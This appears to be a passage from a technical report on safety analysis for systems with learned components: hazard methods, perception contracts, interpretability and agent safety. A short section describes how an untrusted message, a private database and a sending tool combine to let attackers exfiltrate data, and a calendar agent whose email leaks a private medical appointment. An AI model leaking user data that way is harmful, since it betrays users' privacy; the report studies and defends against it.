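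In the same study, the measured agreement between lists depended on how their entries were matched. A program that compared wording missed many pairs that had the same meaning but used different words. Matching by meaning raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Two people matched the entries for the collision-avoidance system, and stricter or more lenient reviewers would have reported a different overlap.

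### FRAM and ordinary variation

Analysts using STPA, FMEA or HAZOP look for a command, a part or a flow that goes wrong. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, started instead from the observation that people and organisations constantly adjust to current conditions, and that these adjustments usually work. Occasionally, several adjustments coincide and reinforce one another. Analysts use his functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to trace how that could happen.

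FRAM also begins by dividing a system into functions. The analyst describes each function by six aspects: its input, its output, the preconditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever controls it, and its timing. These aspects closely resemble the four sides of Ross's boxes. The analyst then asks how each function's output normally varies, for example by being late or imprecise, and follows those variations to the functions that depend on it.

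The emergency brake can show what this adds. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 20.7 metres to stop. If Detect first finds a pedestrian at 30 metres, there are 9.3 metres to spare. Now suppose that four unremarkable things happen on the same evening:

- In the fading light, Detect first finds the pedestrian at 26 metres. This costs 4.0 metres.
- The label changes once, and Track needs another 0.2 seconds to confirm the object. This costs 2.8 metres.
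- The brake fluid is cold, so pressure builds a tenth of a second more slowly. This costs 1.4 metres.
- The road is slightly damp, and the car slows at 6 m/s² instead of 7. This costs 2.3 metres.

Together they use up 10.5 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If any one of them had been absent, the car would have stopped in time. An FMEA analyst who considered them one at a time would have found each harmless.

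An engineer would reach the same answer without FRAM by adding up the worst permitted value of every delay. FRAM is more useful where nobody has written down the limits, as in the work of Uber's operators and the supervisors who rarely reviewed their videos.

FRAM also has considerable drawbacks. If each of the brake's six functions can be early, on time or late, and either precise or imprecise, there are 46,656 combinations, and the analyst has to decide which are worth discussing. Somebody also has to know how the work varies in practice, which usually means watching it or interviewing the people who do it. And FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently fails for Detect, whose output can be excellent on one street and poor on the next. The assumption also failed for the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied.

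### Finding an interface hazard before the accident

None of the trials can show which method would have exposed a particular hazard in time, but we can take some interface hazards from earlier accidents and examples and ask which prompt would have led an analyst to each.

| Hazard | Older methods | STPA | What the analyst has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software suppressed braking for a second without alerting the operator | HAZOP has no flow to examine, because there was no signal | The operator is responsible for emergencies; what must she know, and what tells her? | The design documents |
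| Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed | HAZOP: "no" applied to the earlier positions | Why might the predicted path be wrong when the sensors work? | The rule for discarding positions |
| Two sets of radars could misread each other's signals | FMEA: interference as one way a radar can fail | No arrow connects the radars | The radar frequencies |
| Track measures from the camera, Predict from the bumper | HAZOP: "more" applied to the distance | Why might the estimated distance be wrong? | That there are two possible starting points |

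The first row is the best case for STPA. The gap appears as soon as the analyst fills in the operator's row in the table of responsibilities, which takes no special insight into software or radar. I expect the older methods to miss it quite often, because they examine the functions and flows that exist. FMEA has the advantage in the third row. In the second and fourth, either approach could work, and success depends much more on whether the right programmer takes part than on the method.

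All of this is hindsight, and any prompt seems obvious once we know the answer. The fair test is the one Leveson and Thomas mention, in which the analysts don't know about the accident. To be convincing, it would need several teams for each method and a count of the false leads each team produced along with the real cause. The count matters because a team that lists a thousand possible causes will probably include the right one, but the list will be too long for anyone to act on.

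For learned components, the evidence is weaker still. The Stuttgart students analysed conventional controllers. Sulaman and colleagues assumed a simple object detector, and their STPA lists corrupted or delayed signals and malfunctioning sensors as the causes of the detector's wrong input. It does not include a detector that receives a perfect image but fails to recognise a child. Engineers following the one analysis that identified the hazard would therefore have checked the signals and sensors, when the fault might lie in the training data.

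HILLS and DeepSTPA direct attention to labels and training, but their developers ran no trial with independent teams. Researchers could run one on the emergency brake. They would plant undisclosed faults in its documents, such as a labelling rule that leaves out seated children, a retrained detector whose confidence scores have shifted, and a tracker that restarts when a label changes. Several teams would then analyse the same documents with different methods. Because the researchers would know how many faults they had planted, they could measure recall as the share that each team found.

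## Whether safety shown for the parts carries over to the whole

Even with a complete list of hazards, engineers would still have to show that the emergency brake avoids them. They would prefer to do this one function at a time, because each test would be smaller and, after retraining Detect, they would have to retest only that function. But a function that passes its own tests may depend on something that the rest of the car doesn't provide.

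### The contract rule

A contract states what a component guarantees about its output if certain assumptions about its input hold. In a car where one of these assumptions is false, the guarantee does not apply, so another component or the surroundings must make the assumption true. Engineers call this discharging the assumption.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining two contracts. They write each contract as a triple of assumption, component and guarantee:

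⟨H, A, G⟩ and ⟨true, B, H⟩ together give ⟨true, A ∥ B, G⟩

Here "true" means the component needs no assumption, and A ∥ B means A and B run together. If A guarantees G whenever H holds, and B guarantees H in all circumstances, then A and B together guarantee G in all circumstances.

The emergency brake needs a chain of such contracts. These are illustrative:

| Function | Assumption | Guarantee | What discharges the assumption |
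|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | It is daylight and nothing hides the pedestrian | It never misses the same pedestrian in five successive images | The surroundings, sometimes |
| Track | Detect never misses the same pedestrian five times in a row | Distance from the front bumper, to within 50 centimetres | Detect |
| Predict | Distances start at the front bumper | Time to collision, to within a tenth of a second | Track |
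| Brake | The road is dry | A deceleration of 7 m/s² | The surroundings, on some days |

If Track measured from the camera instead, its guarantee would not match Predict's assumption, and an engineer could find the two-metre error before anyone drove the car, but only if both programmers had written down the point they measure from. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interfaces don't preserve the meanings the contracts depend on. If the labellers boxed only upright people, for example, Detect's guarantee would cover fewer people than Track's assumption.

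The rule also requires B to guarantee H without relying on A, which is a problem in a feedback loop. Track's distances are accurate only if the car's nose stays fairly level. That requires Decide not to brake too hard, but Decide relies on Track's distances. Each contract depends on the other, so both could fail together. Engineers can avoid this circular reasoning by arguing forward in time. If all the guarantees hold at the start, and each one depends only on what held a moment earlier, they continue to hold.

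### Five images in a row

Nobody can show that Detect never misses a pedestrian five times in a row, so its guarantee has to be a probability. Suppose Detect misses a pedestrian in 10% of test images, and Track drops a pedestrian after five successive misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five images is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the misses share a cause, such as a dark coat, the chance can be as high as 0.1. It can't be higher, because missing all five images includes missing the first.

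Most real detectors probably fall between these extremes. For example, if a miss in one image raises the chance of a miss in the next to 80%, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%.

The missing fact concerns the interface between Detect and Track. Detect's testers score each image separately, but Track depends on runs of consecutive images, so both teams can do their work correctly and still not know whether the brake is safe. A useful contract would limit how often Detect misses the same pedestrian in five consecutive images. To check this, testers would have to count pedestrians instead of images, as with Pai's taxiway signs.

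*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that, in simulations of a car following another vehicle, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

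Engineers can also group errors by cause. *The missing link* (2021) extends a safety case with a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single images. If rain causes a detector to misplace an oncoming car, the errors can be treated as independent within rainy conditions. If the car's reflective paint causes the errors, they recur in every image, so the formula must not multiply their probabilities.

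Independence matters much less for functions that must all work. The chance that at least one of them fails is never more than the sum of their separate failure probabilities, however the failures are related, so engineers can safely add failure probabilities along a chain. They can't safely multiply the failure probabilities of backups, such as five images of one pedestrian, because multiplying assumes that the backups fail independently.

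### Which mistakes cause a crash

A detector's mistakes matter only when the rest of the car can't make up for them. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used this fact to search for crashes in a simulation of an emergency brake. The brake uses radar within 30 metres. Beyond that, an image classifier has to recognise the car ahead and put the brake into a warning mode. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible camera images, too many to test them all.

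The search has three steps:

1. Simulate the brake at many speeds and distances, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. The cases that are safe only with the perfect classifier form the "region of uncertainty".
2. Generate pictures for that region and find those that the real classifier gets wrong.
3. Simulate the whole brake with those pictures to check whether it crashes.

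The pictures varied only in the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. In a dark picture with a stationary car 40 metres ahead, the simulated car started at 25 mph (40 km/h) and hit it. From 45 metres at the same speed, it braked in time even though the classifier was wrong. Another network's mistake at about five metres made no difference, because only the radar matters at that distance.

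Researchers trained a network to recognise cows in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of the validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision.

This method finds crashes but can't prove their absence, and it covers only the kinds of variation that someone chose. Restricting the search to the region of uncertainty also assumes that the worst a classifier can do is be wrong all the time. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt that assumption in general, because Uber's software would have kept the woman's earlier positions under any constant label, even a wrong one.

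### Replacing the network with a record of its mistakes

To calculate how likely a failure is, engineers need a model of the network that is small enough to analyse. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

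In their analysis, the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They took these from a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network gives each answer for each true state. The aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead in 7,035 of the 11,108 test images. The network recognised this in 4,748 of those, so the table gives the right answer a probability of 0.675 in that state. A program called PRISM then combined the table with simple models of the steering and the aircraft.

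Two steps of the calculation show how errors combine. For an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead, the published probabilities imply a 27% chance that the controller wrongly turns it right. After that turn, there is a 3.7% chance that the controller turns it right again, past the permitted angle. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% chance of failing this way within two steps. The network's size doesn't matter, because the analysis uses only the table.

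The calculation assumes that the test images are independent, representative samples and that conditions do not change after testing. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent once the aircraft's position and direction are fixed. If glare on the camera caused the first wrong turn, it could easily cause the second, and the true risk would be higher than 1%.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much one shared cause can matter by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's accuracy for direction was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones. For an aircraft that most likely starts on the line and pointing straight, they calculated the worst-case probability of leaving the permitted area within 40 steps:

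| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

An airport that relied on the single model would greatly underestimate the danger at night. It would also have no reason to limit the system to daylight, when it works far better.

Watson and colleagues also give a contract rule for successive stretches of a journey. If the first stretch fails with probability at most ε and the next with at most ε′, the whole fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′). The rule holds only if the first stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition that the second assumes. Ten stretches with a limit of 3% each have a combined limit of 26%, so a small risk for one stretch may be unacceptable for the whole journey. Someone must still identify the relevant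 conditions. If wet tarmac also causes network errors, separate tables for light and dark won't show this.

### What a network would have to guarantee

Engineers can also work in the opposite direction and ask what the rest of the system needs from the network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) was an early proposal to use contracts in this way. In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues removed TaxiNet's network and used a program to compute the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, meaning the one that allows every harmless sequence of outputs and excludes only the dangerous ones.

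The result allows for some wrong answers from the network. For example, if the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, the network may report that it is pointing straight, as long as it reports that the aircraft is on the right. This test is more useful than plain accuracy because it counts only the mistakes that can cause harm. In the coarsest version, the assumption had only seven states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft had 99.

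The other half of the rule, showing that the network meets the assumption, is harder. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible, so they suggest using the assumption to test the network or monitor it at runtime. When they analysed a monitor that could use only the network's own estimates, the probability that the network would violate the assumption approached 1 as the journey grew longer. Such a monitor would keep the aircraft safe but would interrupt almost every long journey.

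*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as a set of limits around a network's possible outputs, wide enough to include its real errors but narrow enough for the whole system to remain safe. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets separate limits for different states of the system using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on past examples to bound errors on new ones. A bound based on data from clear weather may not hold in fog, so the safety of the whole system still depends on an assumption about its surroundings.

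Some designs do not need a guarantee from the network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three. The radar's makers guarantee its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's makers do so if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three distances are accurate, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is.

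Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and used simulations for the remaining conditions. Suppose, for example, that the proof covers 80% of trips and there is enough computing time for 1,000 simulations. Without the proof, if all 1,000 simulated trips run without failure, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.46%. With the proof, only one trip in five needs simulation, so the same computing time covers 5,000 trips and lowers the limit to 0.09%.

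ScenicProver combines contracts by adding up their failure probabilities, so it doesn't assume that components fail independently. It does assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which would be doubtful if two tests used the same faulty simulator. One weak contract also limits the whole result. Vin and colleagues assume at least a 99% probability that full braking slows the car as specified, so they can't guarantee more than 99% for the brake. Their guarantee also applies only to the simulated car. The simulation models the learned camera as the true distance plus random error, so the simulated camera can't miss a car several times in a row for the same reason.

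### Two agents and one forbidden capability

Contracts specify what each part needs from the others. Some safety checks leave this out and ask only whether a part could cause harm by itself. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this is not enough for AI agents, using an example with three capabilities. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. There is one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f

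One agent has only u₁ and another has only u₂, and neither can reach f alone. If they work together, they have both and can reach f. For example, u₁ could be reading a company's private database, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f leaking the data.

The proof is correct, but the idea is old, as Spera acknowledges. An AND gate in a fault tree represents the same kind of dependence, and security researchers have long studied attacks that combine permissions. Spera argues that many current systems check agents or tools separately and then connect them. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a practical case in which an untrusted message, a private database and a tool for sending data are each useful, but together allow an attacker to steal information. A shield that checks for such combinations reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

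Spera's conclusion that better component design can't fix the problem is too strong. If no agent may have u₁, and no rule produces it, then no group of agents can reach f, and an engineer can confirm this by checking each agent separately. The theorem shows that it isn't enough to check that each agent can't reach f alone, but it doesn't rule out stricter limits on each agent. It also leaves room for contracts, since a contract could require an agent that reads the database to send its data only to agents that can't pass it on.

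An analyst can still use the simplest remedy, which is to pool the agents' capabilities and work out what they can reach together. Spera provides a fast algorithm for this, but it only works if someone has written down every rule. With emergent hazards, the usual problem is a rule that nobody thought of.

Some of the paper's other results are less reliable. One theorem states that a new capability never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one, but the three-capability example contradicts this, because adding u₂ to nothing gains one capability while adding it to u₁ gains two. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but most of them are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

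### The calendar agent

Keeping two capabilities apart would also prevent many agents from doing useful work. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon, when they already have a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. Every tool works as designed, but the agent's email to colleagues discloses the reason for the change. The agent needs both to read the calendar and to send email, so a safety rule has to control which information passes from the calendar to the email.

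The researchers adapted STPA to find such problems. They listed the people affected, what those people value, and the loss that would result if the agent failed to respect each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. People invited to a meeting value prompt news of changes, so another loss is a delay in telling them. The researchers turned these losses into two requirements, and then into rules that a program could enforce:

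| Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|
| Emails contain only essential details of the event, with no private reasons unless the user authorises them | Event details are private to anyone not attending, and so is anything derived from them; no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| The agent promptly tells the other attendees about a change | After every change to an event, the agent immediately sends one email to each attendee |

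Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its details are private from him. The program doesn't have to judge whether a title sounds sensitive, but it does need reliable labels. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose requiring tools to state what they can do, whether their data is confidential and how far to trust their output. A separate program would then block some actions, require others, allow some automatically and ask the user about the rest.

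Sensible rules can also conflict. The researchers mention a cautious option of blocking all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent must email the attendees when it moves a meeting, so if it has listed events to find a conflict, it can't obey both rules. A more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the language model before it writes the email. This also helps with information derived from private data, because once a private appointment is in the model's input, it is very hard to tell which of the model's sentences it has influenced.

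Doshi and colleagues described the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. Its analyser checked every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email. With the rules, it found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

This check is stronger evidence than a set of test conversations because it covers every sequence within the length limit, including ones nobody would think to try. A leak that needs a longer sequence could still exist. The check also covers a model of the agent rather than a working agent, since the researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. It also assumes the labels are correct, so if a calendar tool wrongly marked the appointment as public, the rules would let the agent email the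 appointment's title to Bob.

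## Whether a trained network can be divided into functions

The emergency brake's contracts specify nothing inside Detect, the trained network. Engineers can state what the network must guarantee, but if it fails, they can't trace the failure to a smaller function inside it. They could do this for Track because its programmers chose and named its parts before writing the code. Training produced whatever parts Detect has, so someone has to find them afterwards.

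A hazard analyst would want five things from such a division:

1. A person can name what each part does, such as finding legs.
2. The parts together account for nearly all of the network's behaviour.
3. The evidence supports one division, not many equally good ones.
4. The division still applies after retraining.
5. Engineers can change one part without disturbing the others.

A HAZOP team needs named parts to apply its guide words to. Coverage matters because hazards can lie in whatever the analysis leaves out. If the named parts explain Detect's output in 95% of images, the other 5% could contain most of the pedestrians it misses. If many divisions fit equally well, two analysts can write conflicting requirements for the same network. If retraining changes the parts, the analysis goes out of date. If a change to one part disturbs the others, engineers who improve Detect's handling of umbrellas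 must retest it on everything else.

### Dividing the mission

Analysts can leave the network whole and divide what it does over time. *RL-STPA* applies this approach to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, with a single network turning sensor readings into flight commands. The paper divides the mission into three phases: take-off and flight towards the target, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The researchers trained the network on whole missions for 20 million time steps, so that it could learn to balance all its goals, and then tested phases separately.

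For obstacle avoidance, they started the drone at a fixed distance from a tree, with the target on the other side, and varied the wind.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. They flew 20 trials in calm air, and if they flew the same number at 4.5 m/s, a 95% success rate means one failure in 20. A drone that fails one flight in five would have no more than one failure in 20 flights about 7% of the time. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, a hazard the researchers had listed. They then added three million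 time steps of training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

The results also don't cover the transitions between phases. To test one phase alone, testers have to assume how the previous phase ended. Suppose the obstacle test starts five metres from the tree with the drone barely moving. In a real mission, the drone might arrive at its permitted top speed of 15 metres per second and cover those five metres in a third of a second. Phases can also overlap. If a tree stands beside the landing pad, the drone has to descend and avoid the tree at the same time, which neither phase's test covers. Testers could address much of this by recording the drone's position, speed and tilt at the end of each phase in complete missions, and starting the next phase's tests from there.

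The phases have clear names and stay the same after retraining, because they are defined by the mission rather than the network. But engineers can't change one phase by itself. The extra wind training adjusts the same weights the drone uses to land, so it could make landings worse.

### Circuits inside the network

HILLS and DeepSTPA divide a network by layer, but one layer can contribute to many functions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, look for parts that each perform one function.

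Early results were mixed. Pan and Rajan (2020) split image classifiers into one module per class, which engineers could reuse or replace. Csordás and colleagues (2021) identified the weights a network needed for a given operation and found that it often used separate weights for the same operation in different contexts. Lepori and colleagues (2023) had more encouraging results. In several models, they could remove the part that handled one subtask and leave another largely intact.

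Much recent work looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces one behaviour of the network. To find one, researchers usually rely on activation patching, which would work like this for Detect:

1. Run the network on an image with a pedestrian and record what every component outputs.
2. Run it on the same image with the pedestrian edited out.
3. Repeat the second run, but give one component the output it had in the first.

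If a box appears where the pedestrian used to be, that component carries information that Detect uses to find people. Programs measure or estimate this effect for thousands of connections and discard those that make little difference.

Removing a component can have a large effect without revealing what the component does, though. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, so an analyst who called them "the Paris neurons" would have been wrong. A part of Detect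 that only keeps other signals at their usual strength could be mistaken for a pedestrian detector in the same way.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between inputs. To name a function, an analyst would need parts that are both consistent and specific.

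*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, cites studies that partly support Salay and colleagues' claim that retraining can rearrange a network's parts. High-level mechanisms stay consistent between stages of training, but the neurons involved change considerably. Models trained from different random starting points relied mainly on different layers to distinguish the senses of a word. After Detect is retrained, an analyst might therefore find that it still uses legs as evidence but relies on different neurons to do so.

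### Sparse features

Single neurons make poor parts because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active for any input. The features are often easier to name than neurons. In Detect, one feature might respond to wheels and another to shoes.

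In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related kind of dictionary to trace circuits. They replaced parts of a language model with sparse features, then graphed how the active features influenced one another and the answer to a particular prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit this method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. They also point out that it doesn't fully explain how a model directs its attention from one word to another, and that researchers need a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. An analyst who traced circuits in Detect would therefore have a different diagram for each image, rather than a data-flow diagram whose arrows cover every input.

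Sparse features also leave out a lot of what a network does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

The number of features depends on the dictionary size the analyst chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model, and 57% of the features in the smaller one had more than one match in the larger. For example, a "pedestrian" feature might split into "pedestrian at the kerb" and "pedestrian in rain". Such splits would be harmless if the narrow features fitted inside the broad ones, as Yourdon's lower diagrams fit inside the upper ones, but the method has no balancing rule to ensure that they do.

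Repeating the training with a different random start can also change the dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93% of features matched between repeats, but that dictionary had only 15 features. In large dictionaries, about 30% usually match.

### Dividing the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity with a second model, which may not work the way the original does. Parameter decomposition instead divides the original network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training encodes them there.

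A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The newer methods rewrite each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, v, and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the output. In Detect, v might match a pair of legs and u might raise the score for a pedestrian.

The first version of the method made each part as large as the whole network's set of weights, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller pieces and a second network that predicts which pieces are needed for each input. To check a prediction, the program fully or partly switches off random combinations of the other pieces. If the prediction is right, the output should hardly change.

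Bushnaq and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, made this check stricter by searching for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. Two pieces can cancel each other out, so that the output changes only if one is removed without the other. A check that always removed both would miss this.

In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205 on average for each token, or word fragment. Many have a clear role. One responds to forms of "to be", and another to words like "and", "or" and "but". The number of pieces seems to depend more on the model than on the analyst's choice. When the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

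But the pieces account for less of the model's behaviour than an analyst would want. When reduced to the pieces marked as needed, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The loss is smaller than that figure suggests, because networks usually improve fastest early in training, but a similar loss could still matter in a pedestrian detector, which may learn its rarest cases late.

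The harsher check also breaks the model if it runs for long enough. After 20 rounds of searching, the model still wrote partly sensible text, but after 320 rounds its predictions bore little relation to the original model's, even though the program had switched off only pieces marked as unneeded. In one example, the researchers found 14 pieces that seemed to explain how the model closed an angle bracket, but the explanation failed completely under the harsher check. For a similar prediction slightly earlier in the same text, they used that check to build a graph with 162 pieces.

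Two runs of the method on the same model agree only partly. On a scale where 1 means identical, the closest patterns from two runs scored about 0.5 on average, compared with 0.13 before the method had learned anything. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division, since it may have many equally good ones.

They also took a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output pattern by hand so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. This worked, but retraining a small part of the model by an ordinary method, using 947 examples, achieved the same effect with less disturbance elsewhere. The researchers had also chosen a task that looked easy. An engineer who edited Detect's response to umbrellas in this way would still have to run the full set of tests.

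### Building the division in

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to be easier to divide. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

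One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. The models could still do the tasks when researchers disabled everything outside circuits like this one, but performance fell severely when they disabled only the circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the remaining weights in such models one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

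Another circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not taken apart, made the same mistake. Working out from a design how it could fail is close to what a hazard analyst does.

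Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and have not found a way to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A pedestrian detector can be much smaller than a leading language model, so a car maker might accept the extra computing needed for training. Extra computing in use would be harder to accept, because the brake allows only 0.1 seconds to capture an image and run Detect. A hundredfold increase could make this step take many times longer than the whole half-second delay. It is also unclear whether a method that works for brackets in Python code would work for detecting a child in the rain.

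Engineers can also choose the parts before training. Instead of a single network for Detect, they could train one network to find anything that might be a person and another to classify each candidate as a person or not, each with its own labelled images and accuracy requirement. Retraining would not change the names and boundaries of these parts, because the engineers had set them.

This modular training loses information. If the first network passes on only a cropped picture, the second can't use the rest of the scene, such as a ball rolling into the road. The engineers could recover some accuracy by training both networks together, but the data passing between them might no longer match its label. Each network would also still be indivisible.

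### Many explanations of one network

Even a clear and complete explanation of a network may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logical operations can be combined to compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either.

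Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each circuit gave the right answer every time on its own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to changes as the algorithm did. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

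The strongest objection to giving internal parts their own safety requirements is that more than one explanation can fit the same network equally well. An analyst might require the part that checks for "both true" to be right 99.99% of the time, although under another of these explanations the network has no such part.

Larger networks seem to have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Yavuz looked for alternatives in three small language models, using questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to the values they had on a question about the first step alone, the models switched to ranking the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested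 all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the ranking.

These findings would cause different problems in a failure analysis. If two circuits can each perform the whole task, damage to one may change nothing, so an FMEA that considers one failure at a time could rate both as harmless. In Yavuz's models, disturbing either of two separate groups was enough to change the answer, so a requirement on one group would not protect against errors in the other.

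One reply is that the circuits differ but the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task in which the model repeats a sequence it has already read. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core provided at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small networks to follow two distinct rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those networks.

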